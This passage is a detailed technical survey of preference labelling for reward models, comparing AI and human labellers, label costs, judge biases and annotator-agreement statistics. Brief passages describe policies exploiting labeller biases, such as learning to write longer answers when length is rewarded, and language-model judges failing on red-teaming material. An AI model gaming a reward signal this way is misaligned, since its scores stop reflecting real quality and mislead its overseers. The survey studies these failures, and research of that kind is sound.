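Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known test of whether such labels can replace human ones, in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and this Lee is not the Lee of *B-Pref*.) For each of three tasks (summarising online posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue), they trained one reward model on existing human labels and another on labels from Google's PaLM 2 Large. They then trained a smaller policy with each reward model and had people judge the results.

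| Task | Measure | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | preferred to the starting policy | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful dialogue | preferred to the starting policy | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless dialogue | share of answers rated harmless | 76% | 88% |

The starting policy, trained only on example answers, was harmless 64% of the time. On the other two tasks, the difference between human and AI labels was too small to matter.

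Policies also improved when the labeller was no larger than the policy, and even when it was the same model that training started from, so the labeller didn't have to be more capable than the policy. In another variant, the researchers dropped the reward model and had a language model score each answer during training, which worked better than the standard method. This avoids a reward model that becomes outdated as the policy changes, but requires a call to the language model for every answer the policy produces.

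These results made AI feedback a credible substitute for crowd labels. Policies trained on the two kinds of label were similarly good, but this doesn't show that the AI labels were correct, because crowd labels also contain many mistakes. Lambert describes how developers later used the same methods to evaluate finished models and to grade answers against rubrics in subjects where no program can check the result.

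### What a label costs

Lee, Phatale and colleagues estimated that AI labels were more than ten times cheaper than human labels. A commercial annotation service charged about 11 cents per 50 words, so a human label cost 67 cents for a post and two summaries totalling about 300 words. A GPT-4 label cost about 6 cents at 2023 prices. That covered 830 tokens (word fragments) of prompt and 61 tokens of reasoning, each paid for twice because the model compared the summaries in both orders.

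The same calculation works for any model:

$$\text{price per label} = \frac{m\,(n_{\text{in}}\,p_{\text{in}} + n_{\text{out}}\,p_{\text{out}})}{1 - x}$$

Here $m$ is the number of calls per pair, $n_{\text{in}}$ and $n_{\text{out}}$ are the tokens read and written per call, $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ are the prices per token, and $x$ is the share of pairs discarded because the answers conflict. Mowshowitz (2026) lists Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models in late 2026, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. The table applies those prices to the summary task, with no discards, and compares the result with the human wages from earlier sections.

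| Labeller and material | Per comparison | 5,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor at minimum wage, video clips (2017) | $0.007 | $36 |
| Fable 5.2, summaries, 61 tokens of reasoning | $0.018 | $91 |
| Fable 5.2, summaries, 1,000 tokens of reasoning | $0.093 | $466 |
| Annotation service, summaries (2023) | $0.67 | $3,350 |
| Practising lawyer, legal answers (2026) | $4 | $20,000 |

The rows cover different material, so they can't be used to rank the labellers, but they show where a model saves money. When a person needs under four seconds to label a clip, a top model costs more in fees than the person does in wages, although using the model spares the team recruitment and waiting. For long documents and expert readers, the model costs a small fraction of the human price. Most of the model's price comes from reasoning, so the same model can cost five times as much when it reasons for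 longer. Discarding a third of the pairs raises the cost of each remaining label by 50%.

Choosing a cheaper model changes the cost of labelling more than anything else. Tu, Sun and colleagues (2025) used both GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini to label robot behaviour in *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model*. GPT-4o cost about 20 times as much per token, but it was clearly more accurate and more likely to answer "equal" when two clips were similar.

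### Agreement with people, and where it fails

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) treats AI feedback as replacing the probability that a person prefers the first answer with the probability that a language model does. Where the two probabilities differ systematically, more AI labels only make the reward model match the AI's preferences more closely.

*Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues in which GPT-4 agreed with people on ordinary chatbot answers about as often as people agreed with one another. Huang and colleagues' figure for GPT-5 is consistent with this. But Zheng and colleagues also found that models favoured longer answers and answers they had written themselves. Training can magnify both preferences. A policy rewarded for length learns to write longer answers,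 and a policy from the same model family as its labeller may start with an undeserved advantage.

Agreement on ordinary answers is also a poor predictor of agreement on unusual ones. The same paper cites a 2026 study by Schwinn and colleagues of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke harmful output. This changes the material being judged, and language models judging its harmfulness could do little better than guess. A labeller for safety training will meet such material constantly. Vision adds other problems, as with the vision-language model that was worst at rating the best robot policies.

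### Judging research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research, a subject on which experts themselves struggle to agree. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions, such as why a defence that scores well in tests fails against new attacks. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers read each proposal, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores.

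Before discussion, a researcher's preference matched that of the researchers in the other pair 53% of the time, about the same as chance. Agreement rose to 68% after discussion, counting only judgements in which the researcher was strongly confident. The final test kept 92 pairs of proposals that one strongly confident researcher had rated at least two points apart. Baig and colleagues estimated that other researchers would agree with the labels on these pairs 77% of the time.

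The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the lowest agreed 41% of the time. With 92 pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so only Fable 5 was distinguishable from guessing, and barely. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, though they were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

The errors illustrate how a model can apply its own reading of the criteria. The human researchers and the models had the same instruction not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question. Yet the models' explanations suggested that the question had driven 42% of their choices when both proposals answered the same question, compared with 5% when the questions differed. Removing the question from the prompt raised accuracy by 17 percentage points on the 18 same-question pairs. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the other 74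 pairs. If that figure and its overall 60% come from the same runs, it was right on only about a quarter of the same-question pairs.

Position bias was the other main problem. Swapping two proposals moved a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points, and the models that moved most tended to score worst, even after Baig and colleagues averaged the two orders. A large shift therefore probably means that the model has no clear preference between the two proposals. A team can measure the shift as a warning sign without paying for human labels.

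Two remedies had mixed results. More reasoning raised Fable 5 from 48% to 60% but didn't reliably help the other models. Adding examples of the researchers' preferences to the prompt helped only some models. The models often used the examples to infer which techniques a particular researcher liked, which wouldn't carry over to new topics.

In the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, one reader objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough time or information to form a considered opinion. The researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and the models could not search the web. The objection is fair for research judgement in general, but it matters less for labelling, since few projects can spend even ten minutes on each item.

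### Robots without a scripted teacher

A language-model labeller would remove the need for an existing reward function for a simulated robot. Three methods try this, using the model in different ways.

*PrefCLM* gives ten copies of GPT-4o a description of the task and the robot, and each copy writes a scoring function in code without seeing any clips. These functions, which are in effect rule-based teachers, then label every pair, so the number of calls to the model doesn't grow with the number of labels. Each function scores a whole segment, so it can penalise faults that don't show in a single time step, such as hopping on one leg.

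The functions score different qualities, and the method combines them by how strongly each favours one response instead of counting votes. It first rescales each function's two scores to add up to 1. It then marks some of the belief as undecided, up to a maximum of 30% when the scores are equal, and divides the rest in proportion to the scores. Finally, it uses a rule from Dempster–Shafer theory for combining uncertain evidence, which multiplies the beliefs together and discards the part that conflicts.

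Suppose one function scores two segments 9 and 1, while two others each score them 4.5 and 5.5. A majority vote would choose the second segment, but the combined belief is 82% for the first, 17% for the second and 1% undecided, because the first function's scores are far apart and the others' are close together. The rule's weakness is that its result depends on the zero point of each function's scale. If the first function had added 100 points to both scores, they would be 109 and 101, and would barely favour the first segment.

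PrefCLM was tested on three walking and running tasks and three Meta-World tasks with a robot arm, using between 600 and 5,000 labels per task. It came close to scripted teachers on most tasks and beat them at pressing a button and unlocking a door. On the running task it earned no more reward than the scripted teacher, but its robot ran on both legs, whereas the scripted teacher's robot hopped on its back leg. Combining the functions' beliefs worked better than taking a majority vote. Increasing the number of functions from one to three and then to ten improved results, but 20 did no better than ten. On the hardest tasks, it also helped to have an expert label 15 pairs and to drop the functions that disagreed with the expert.

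PrefCLM can also take spoken requests. Ten staff and students at one university tried a robot arm that brought a spoon to their mouths, and commented on its movements three times during training. The models revised their functions after each round of comments. Participants were more satisfied with the resulting policy than with either the original policy or one tuned by a single model. The second comparison is more informative, because the original policy had not been adapted to anyone.

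Tu and colleagues instead have a model compare every pair of segments. Their method, RL-SaLLM-F, converts each segment into a list of coordinates, such as the positions of the gripper and the button, and asks GPT-4o-mini which segment is closer to achieving the task. It asks again with the order reversed and discards the pair if the answers conflict. The simplest version, which asks only once per pair, agreed with a scripted teacher only 58.2% of the time on the button task, and the robot never learned to press the button.

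Early in training, both segments are usually failures, which makes them hard to compare. If the arm drifts upwards in one and back and to the left in the other, a person would struggle to choose too. Reversing the order raised accuracy to 64.8%, which still wasn't enough. The method therefore also has the model write an improved version of the better segment in each pair, starting from the same position, and the program records the written version as preferred to the original. The written movements needn't be physically possible, because they only train the reward model.

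| | Button Press | Door Open | Door Unlock | Handle Pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, full method | 72.3% | 65.2% | 71.7% | 67.7% |
| Accuracy, order not reversed | 63.1% | 60.1% | 66.3% | 61.1% |
| Accuracy, no written segments | 64.8% | 60.6% | 66.3% | 65.9% |
| Pairs discarded, full method | 36.7% | 37.9% | 34.1% | 37.4% |

Accuracy here means agreement with a scripted teacher, which picks a winner even when two segments are almost equal, so some disagreements are not real mistakes. When Tu and colleagues kept the conflicting pairs as ties, the reward model got worse, as expected from the earlier distinction between "equal" and "cannot tell".

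With 2,000 queries per run, the full method did about as well as a scripted teacher across eight Meta-World tasks. It did better on some tasks but learned more slowly on others, and on two it matched a policy trained directly on the true reward. All eight tasks have a simple goal that coordinates describe completely. It would be much harder to judge whether a gait looks natural from a list of numbers.

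The third method, *PRIMT* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), has a language model and a vision-language model both judge the behaviour, then combines their judgements. To address early failures, it fills the store of experience with model-generated behaviour before training begins. Later it alters recorded behaviour to help the reward model learn which moments mattered. On two movement tasks and six robot-arm tasks, it outperformed both scripted teachers and earlier methods based on language models.

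### Writing answers instead of comparing them

The written segments in RL-SaLLM-F suggest that a model may be more useful for writing segments than for judging them. Removing them harmed the policies more than removing the order check did. The segments the model wrote also scored higher on the true reward than the ones it had picked as winners. Ranking two failed attempts at pressing a button requires weighing small differences between bad movements, while writing a better attempt requires only knowing that the gripper should go to the button. The new pair needs no separate judgement, because the program automatically labels the written segment as the better one.

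The strongest evidence for using comparisons comes from Lee, Phatale and colleagues. They found that a model improved by learning from its own comparisons, so its judgements must have contained information about quality that its best answers lacked. Tu and colleagues found that robots trained only on the written segments improved quickly at first and then often became unstable. Written improvements may also differ from ordinary behaviour in irrelevant ways, such as unusually smooth movement or, in text, a recognisable style, and a reward model could learn to score these differences. The two uses therefore work best together, with written answers supplying clear examples while comparisons cover the policy's actual behaviour.

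### Sending only some pairs to people

A team can have a model label the whole dataset and pay people to relabel the pairs where their judgement adds most, but those pairs are hard to find. Suppose the model mislabels 2,000 of 10,000 pairs and the team can afford to relabel 700. If people correct 700 pairs picked at random, they fix about 140 mistakes and the error rate falls from 20% to 18.6%. If all 700 are pairs the model mislabelled, it falls to 13%.

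In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2024) chose which pairs to give to people by predicting how good the resulting reward model would be. They collected about 10,000 pairs with both human and AI labels and trained reward models on different mixtures of the two. They used the results to learn to predict a reward model's performance from the features of the pairs given to people. Their program then searches for the mixture with the best predicted performance, which also determines the share of human labels. Reward models trained on the chosen mixtures did 7% to 13% better on RewardBench than those trained on human or AI labels alone, and the method also worked on other datasets. Human labels helped most on prompts of moderate complexity or moderate safety concern.

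The gain over purely human labels matters as much as the saving, because it means the model was the better labeller for some pairs. However, building the router took two sets of labels for every pair, so a small project would have to use a router that someone else had trained.

*RLTHF*, by Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), doesn't need such a dataset. A language model labels all the pairs, and a reward model learns from those labels. The reward model's scores help identify pairs the language model probably mislabelled, people correct some of them, and the cycle repeats. On a summarisation dataset and Anthropic's hh-rlhf data, the method matched the results of full human labelling with 6% to 7% of the human work. As the arithmetic above shows, so few corrections alone can't repair a dataset with many errors, and the method also relies on picking out the AI labels that are likely to be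 right.

Schemes of this kind are good at finding labels that don't fit the rest, but much worse at finding errors that the language model makes consistently. If a labeller always prefers the longer answer, a reward model trained on its labels will learn to do the same, so the reward model's scores will agree with the mistaken labels. To catch such errors, some of the human labelling budget has to go to pairs chosen at random, including ones on which the language model and the reward model confidently agree.

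## Measuring agreement among people and with a program

Human labels can reveal a language model's errors only if the labellers are reliable. A new task has no true reward to compare the labels with, so a team has to look for contradictions instead. The table lists four common checks.

| Check | What it needs | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between raters | several raters per pair | carelessness, unclear criteria and differences of taste, mixed together | a mistake that everyone makes |
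| The same question twice | a few per cent more questions | guessing and wavering | a consistent misreading of the criteria |
| Cycles | every comparison within a small set of items | random slips | a consistent but wrong order |
| Expert answers | some expert time | misread criteria | mistakes the experts share |

### Percentage agreement and Fleiss' kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is how often two raters give the same answer, but raters can agree by chance. Two people who toss coins to choose between left and right agree half the time, so 60% agreement is a poor result.

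**Fleiss' kappa** corrects for luck and works for any number of raters. Suppose that $n$ raters judge each comparison, and that $n_{ij}$ of them give answer $j$ to comparison $i$. The agreement on that comparison is the share of all possible pairs of raters who gave the same answer:

$$P_i = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_j n_{ij}(n_{ij} - 1)$$

Let $\bar P$ be the average of these values, and let $p_j$ be the share of all votes that went to answer $j$. Raters who voted at random in those proportions would agree with probability $P_e = \sum_j p_j^2$. Kappa is the agreement above that level, as a share of the most that is possible:

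$$\kappa = \frac{\bar P - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here is an invented example with five raters and four comparisons:

| Comparison | Left | Right | Equal | $P_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Share of votes | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | mean 0.625 |

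Chance agreement is 0.25 + 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.42, so kappa is 0.205/0.58, or about 0.35.

If the two possible answers were equally common, the same correction gives kappas for Dai and colleagues' workers of about 0.23 for overall preferences and 0.38 for helpfulness rankings.

When two answers are equally common, kappa can be calculated from the raters' accuracy. If every rater picks the better item with probability $a$, and their errors are independent, two raters agree with probability $a^2 + (1-a)^2$, so $\kappa = (2a-1)^2$. A kappa of 0.1 corresponds to raters who are right 66% of the time, and a kappa of 0.45 to raters who are right 84% of the time. A majority vote can therefore be reliable even when kappa is low. At a kappa of 0.1, the majority of 50 such raters would be right about 98% of the time. This no longer holds if the raters share a misunderstanding, because their errors are then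 not independent.

Kappa can also mislead when nearly all the answers are the same. In *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark for how chatbots use what they know about a user's preferences, two annotators checked the material. On one question they agreed 99.25% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa (a similar measure for two raters) of 0.985. On another they agreed 99.5% of the time, but kappa was 0.000. Kappa is zero if, for example, one annotator gives the same answer 200 times and the other gives it 199 times. Such annotators agree about the usual case, but there is no evidence that they would agree about an exception.

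Some researchers describe kappa values in words, such as "moderate" for 0.41 to 0.60. The statisticians who proposed that scale based it on their own opinion. Kappa also tends to be higher when there are fewer possible answers, so kappas from a project that allows "equal" and "cannot tell" can't be compared directly with those from a project that forces a choice.

### Asking the same person twice

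Asking the same person twice shows how much of the disagreement comes from people changing their minds. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two chatbot answers to their own questions, one of which used stored information about them. Ten of them returned three days later and repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. The figure was 73.9% where they had first called one answer "much better" and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better". With so few comparisons, this difference could be chance, but because of it the researchers tested their reward model only on the "much better" pairs.

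The formula for agreement between two raters also works for one person answering twice. If each answer has an 80% chance of reflecting the person's settled view (a flip rate of 20%), the two answers match 68% of the time. The true rate of reversals was probably lower, because the study also counted a move to "about the same" as a change.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. In their example, 500 extra ratings add $250 to a budget of $5,000. They suggest at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator. With 20 repeats and 80% agreement, the standard error is about 9 percentage points, which is small enough to identify someone who clicks at random but too large to rank careful annotators.

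Swapping the order of the items shows whether raters have position bias, as it does with language models. Rewording an item without changing its meaning shows whether raters are responding to the phrasing.

### Cycles

A person who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A has contradicted themselves. Suppose the items have a true order and every comparison has the same flip rate $\epsilon$. The three labels form a cycle if only the comparison of A and C is wrong, or if only that one is right. The probability is

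$$\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^2 + \epsilon^2(1-\epsilon) = \epsilon(1-\epsilon)$$

A flip rate of 10% produces cycles in 9% of triples, and pure guessing produces them in 25%. The share of triples that form cycles therefore gives a rough estimate of the flip rate without repeating a question or consulting an expert. But this only works if the labeller compares every item in the set with every other. If each clip appears in a single pair, cycles can't occur.

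*Voting with the Graph* (2025) applies this check to language-model labellers and treats their cycles as random errors. It points out that a labeller can be accurate overall and still produce many cycles. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) uses cycles to find groups of unreliable labels, then corrects those labels or gives them less weight.

Cycles in a crowd's majority labels are harder to interpret, because they can arise without any mistake. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) gives the standard example:

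| Rater | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Majority votes can form a cycle even when each rater is consistent. With three raters, A can beat B by two votes to one, B can beat C by two to one, and C can beat A by two to one. A team should therefore check each person's answers for cycles before checking the majority vote.

Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) did both with a dataset of AI-generated graphic designs, which is also called *TASTE* but is unrelated to the study of research proposals. Two panels of five professional designers compared four designs for each prompt, two at a time. A designer who chose at random would produce at least one cycle on 62.5% of prompts, but the released data contain no cycles within any one designer's answers. This may be partly because the designers kept comparing until they settled on a ranking.

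The designers agreed with one another much less than with themselves. Zhu and colleagues estimated that one designer's choices could predict the panel's majority only 74% of the time. To find out why raters disagree, they recommend considering average agreement, the size of the majorities and cycles in the majority vote together. Agreement is low both when raters answer at random and when they split into two camps with opposite tastes, but random answers produce many cycles, while two camps produce none because the larger one wins every vote. On all nine criteria, the designers' answers differed significantly from random ones on at least two of the three measures. The signal was about twice as strong for typography and spatial accuracy as for colour harmony.

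### Comparing labels with expert answers

Comparing a crowd's labels with expert answers can show that the whole crowd has misread the criteria. Yuan and colleagues ran this kind of check on the left-turn task and found 98% agreement. OpenAI ran a similar check when it hired labellers for InstructGPT. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), the company generally turned down applicants who agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time.

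That paper calls this the extension model of labelling. The labellers stand in for the designers, so a labeller who disagrees with the designers is wrong by definition. This is reasonable for a walking robot, since the designer decides what counts as good walking, but less so when a project wants to know what the public thinks is harmful. Experts also have to agree among themselves, and the safety researchers in Baig and colleagues' study initially agreed barely more often than they would have by chance.

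### A crowd compared with a scripted teacher

In simulation, researchers can compare these forms of agreement with what matters most, the quality of the trained policy. The most thorough test is in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (2024), for which Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues at Apple trained a simulated two-legged robot to stand, walk and run. For each task, they trained one policy on a crowd's labels, another on labels from an error-free scripted teacher, and a third directly on the hand-written reward.

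Each policy trained for 500,000 steps, with ten rounds of labelling from step 10,000 to step 190,000. In each round the crowd compared 200 pairs of clips, with 50 people judging each pair. They could choose either clip, "equal" or "cannot tell", and the most common answer became the label. The researchers dropped pairs where that answer was "cannot tell" (at most 27 in a round) and used 100 of the others to train the reward model. Altogether, 2,033 people gave about 280,000 judgements.

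The robot had not learned anything about the tasks before the first round, so the crowd judged the same 200 pairs for standing, walking and running. Each score in the table is a policy's true reward divided by the true reward of a policy trained directly on that reward, so 1 means the two policies are equally good.

| | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd labels matching scripted labels, first round | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
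| Score after the first round: crowd | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| Score after the first round: scripted | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Average score, steps 0–190,000: crowd | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Average score, steps 0–190,000: scripted | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Average score, steps 190,000–500,000: crowd | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Average score, steps 190,000–500,000: scripted | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

After one round, the crowd's labels had produced better policies than the scripted labels on all three tasks. (The score of 1.01 for running probably means only that the policy trained on the true reward couldn't run yet either.) The two sources of labels then gave about equal results until the last round, after which the policies trained on scripted labels were better, especially at standing.

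Agreement between the crowd's labels and the scripted teacher's predicted these results poorly. In the first round, the crowd and the scripted teacher disagreed most about running, yet the two policies differed least on running.

Agreement within the crowd was also a poor guide to how well the crowd did compared with the scripted teacher. Fleiss' kappa rose from about 0.1 in the first round, when the crowd did better than the scripted teacher, to 0.45 in the last, when it did worse.

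Metcalf and colleagues also tried using agreement to choose the training data. They took the first-round pairs and trained on the 100 with the highest agreement, the 100 with the lowest, or 100 at random:

| Pairs used | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| Random | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| Lowest agreement | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

The pairs with the lowest agreement were the worst choice on every task. But the pairs with the highest agreement did worse than a random selection on standing and walking, and their small lead on running was within the variation between runs. Because only 173 pairs were usable, the highest and lowest sets shared 27 pairs, so the real contrast between them is probably larger than measured.

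### Why agreement and usefulness came apart

The most likely explanation for the crowd's early advantage is its use of "equal" answers. In the first round, most clips show a robot flailing on the ground. The crowd often answered "equal", but the scripted teacher never recorded a tie in that round because one clip's total was always at least slightly higher. If the reward model currently gives two such clips the same total, an "equal" label leaves the totals unchanged, while a label that names a winner pushes them apart with a force of 0.5, on the scale used in the first section. Naming a winner therefore trains the reward model to score clips by an accidental difference. Metcalf and colleagues give the same explanation, though they didn't test it by removing the ties.

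Ties also distort the measures of agreement. Because the scripted teacher gave none, every "equal" from the crowd counted as a mismatch. The score that Metcalf and colleagues used to select pairs has a similar problem. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the shares of the vote for the two clips, the score is

$$\frac{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{x_1^2 + x_2^2} - 1}{\sqrt{2} - 1}$$

The published formula multiplies by $\sqrt{2}-1$ instead of dividing, apparently by mistake. A unanimous vote for one clip scores 1, a vote of 80% to 20% scores 0.40, and an even split scores 0. The paper represents a tie as (0.5, 0.5), so a pair that all 50 people call "equal" would also score 0. The score measures how strongly the crowd prefers one clip. Selecting the pairs with the highest scores would remove the ties that seem to have helped.

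Pairs on which all labellers agree may also be less informative. If one robot is clearly upright and the other is on its back, the reward model will learn that difference from a few such pairs, and the rest will add little.

The crowd's late disadvantage needs a different explanation, because by the eighth round raters agreed strongly on most pairs for the standing task. Yet over the whole of training, the crowd matched the scripted teacher least on standing, which also ended with the largest gap in score. This suggests that people shared an idea of good standing that differed from what the reward function rewarded. Measured against that reward, the difference is a systematic error, which even 50 raters per pair can't average out. Similarly, the crowd's labels for walking trained a policy that took both feet off the ground at once, which is technically running.

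Metcalf and colleagues conclude that people find it harder to guide a policy as it gets closer to the target behaviour. They also suggest that the comparisons became easier, because kappa rose. Both could be true if people can easily see which clip they prefer but the reward depends on details they don't notice. But the late gap isn't clear evidence that the late labels were worse. No labels arrived after step 190,000, so each policy relied on a fixed reward model from then on, and the scores depend on how well that model generalised to behaviour nobody had labelled.

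*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) later found a smaller gap. Its training method averaged 78.6 across seven robot datasets with scripted labels and 75.5 with human ones. The largest difference was on a walking dataset that includes expert behaviour, where the method scored 108.1 with scripted labels and 90.8 with human ones, as one would expect if people struggle to judge good walking. But human labels did slightly better on a hopping dataset that also includes expert behaviour.

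### Separating error from difference of opinion

Disagreement caused by random slips is harmless to a reward model because the slips average out. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) traces disagreement to the data (such as an ambiguous sentence), the task (unclear instructions or an awkward interface) and the annotators (their backgrounds, preferences and mistakes). It also distinguishes random variation from systematic variation, which a model can learn.

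Asking raters the same question more than once helps to distinguish slips from differences in taste or in how they read the criteria. On average, raters can't agree with one another more often than they agree with themselves. If they repeat their own answers 68% of the time and agree with one another 68% of the time, slips are enough to explain the disagreement. If they repeat their own answers 90% of the time but agree with one another only 65% of the time, most of the disagreement comes from different tastes or readings of the criteria.

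*Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined 100 examples of disagreement from each of two language-model datasets to find the causes. People disagreed about the layout of answers, taste, and refusals, including which of two refusals was better. People can disagree in all these ways without anyone making a mistake. The published version of HelpSteer2, one of the datasets, leaves out examples with high disagreement, so it appears more consistent than its raters were.

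In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) built a dataset to study disagreement about harm. They had 100 people rate 150 requests to a chatbot from 0 (harmless) to 100 (as harmful as possible), according to their own values. The researchers deliberately chose borderline requests, and 64% came from the middle three of eleven levels of harm. Features of the request explained about 27% of the variation in ratings, while the raters' backgrounds and values alone explained about 2%.

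### Whether raters have a stable preference

Ghafouri and colleagues raise a more basic doubt. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions on which they have no opinion, and the same may be true of annotators. They distinguish four kinds of answer:

- **Non-attitude:** the rater has no preference and answers because the task requires it.
- **Constructed preference:** the rater forms a judgement on the spot from whatever stands out, and might judge differently another time.
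- **Measurement artefact:** the rater has misunderstood the task or not read the answer.
- **Genuine preference:** the rater has a real view, though it may not be fully formed.

Their clearest evidence comes from PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers on a 100-point scale. They found 44 cases in which someone gave identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classed 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled view. They studied only inconsistent ratings, so these proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are. Many of the cases were greetings and thanks, which a project could leave out.

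PluriHarms also tested whether wording affected ratings. It used three pairs of requests that a single researcher had judged equivalent, and 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a similar request in different words. However, the raters may have seen a real difference between the two reactor requests, since their average scores were 79.6 and 64.7.

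The paper's best-known result concerns what happens when a project removes inconsistent annotators. According to its abstract, doing so reverses the majority's verdict on whether a request is harmful for 18.6% of requests. To measure inconsistency, the researchers grouped the requests by theme, such as child harm or privacy, and calculated

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of a person's ratings within a theme}}{\text{variance expected in a random set of that person's ratings}}$$

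They split the annotators at the median for consistency and repeatedly drew groups of five from each half. A request counted as harmful if most of the five rated it above 50. Compared with groups drawn from all the annotators, the verdict changed for 17 requests with the more consistent half and for 11 with the less consistent half. Seventeen out of 150 is 11.3%. The paper's 18.6% is close to the two counts combined (28 out of 150), but it may instead refer to a smaller set of requests. The paper doesn't show the calculation.

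The measure may also score careful annotators as inconsistent, because each theme can contain both mild and severe requests, which they rate differently. Someone who gives 100 to anything involving children will look very consistent on that theme. This might partly explain why the more consistent half rated requests 13.2 points more harmful on average. Whatever the reason, removing the other half would raise the overall average by about half that amount and replace the crowd's standard of harm with that of its stricter members. It is unclear how far the result applies to ordinary data, because PluriHarms consists mostly of borderline cases, where majorities are easy to reverse. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such a filter would produce a better reward model.

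### Choice blindness

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested how firmly annotators hold to their choices. The experiment adapts a 2005 study in which people chose the more attractive of two faces, then explained their choice while looking at the photograph they had rejected. They noticed only 13% of the swaps as they happened. Psychologists call this failure to notice **choice blindness**.

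Wu had 50 online participants each compare 20 pairs of chatbot answers from Anthropic's hh-rlhf dataset. After 10 of the 20 choices, Wu showed the participant one answer from the pair on a new page and asked why they had chosen it. On four of these 10 pages, the answer was the one they had rejected, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one".

Participants objected to only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 never objected. One person had chosen an answer that connected the name "morning star" with the planet Venus. After the swap, the same person praised the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, as specific and accurate.

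A swap counted as detected only if the participant wrote that the answer was not the one they had chosen, so the count could miss people who noticed but didn't object. Some of the written reasons fitted the original answer better than the one shown, and nine people who never objected described the swap in a later questionnaire. In all, 40% of participants showed some awareness of it.

Wu argues that people form their preferences while answering, so the labels depend on how the question is asked. The experiment more directly supports a narrower conclusion, that asking annotators to review or explain their choices will probably not reveal a software fault that reverses their labels. The 91% figure does not measure how often labels are wrong, because the swaps came after the participants had made their choices. People may judge two short texts carefully and then forget which was which.

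Another of Wu's results says more about the labels themselves. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, below the 63% agreement that its creators had found between researchers and annotators. If both sets of labels contain independent errors at the same rate, 56.1% agreement means that each label is right about two-thirds of the time. (Wu also trained reward models on deliberately corrupted labels, which the next section covers.)

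### Estimated noise in public datasets

Researchers can't repeat questions once a project is over and its annotators have gone. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead used Cleanlab, a program that estimates how many labels in an existing dataset are wrong. Cleanlab flags a label when a classifier that wasn't trained on the labelled example confidently predicts a different label.

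| Dataset | Labels from | What the labeller recorded | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | people and AI | severity of harm, 0–3 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | people | helpfulness, 0–4 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | overall score, 1–10 | 6.09% |
| hh-rlhf | people | the better of two answers | 38.97% |
| SHP | people | the better of two Reddit replies | 47.77% |

Pan and colleagues treat the flagged share as an estimate of noise, but the three datasets with low figures contain a score for each answer, while the two with high figures contain comparisons. Their method labels single answers as good or bad, and their count of 321,600 examples in hh-rlhf is exactly twice its 160,800 training pairs. The program therefore seems to have examined each answer separately, with "chosen" and "rejected" as the labels.

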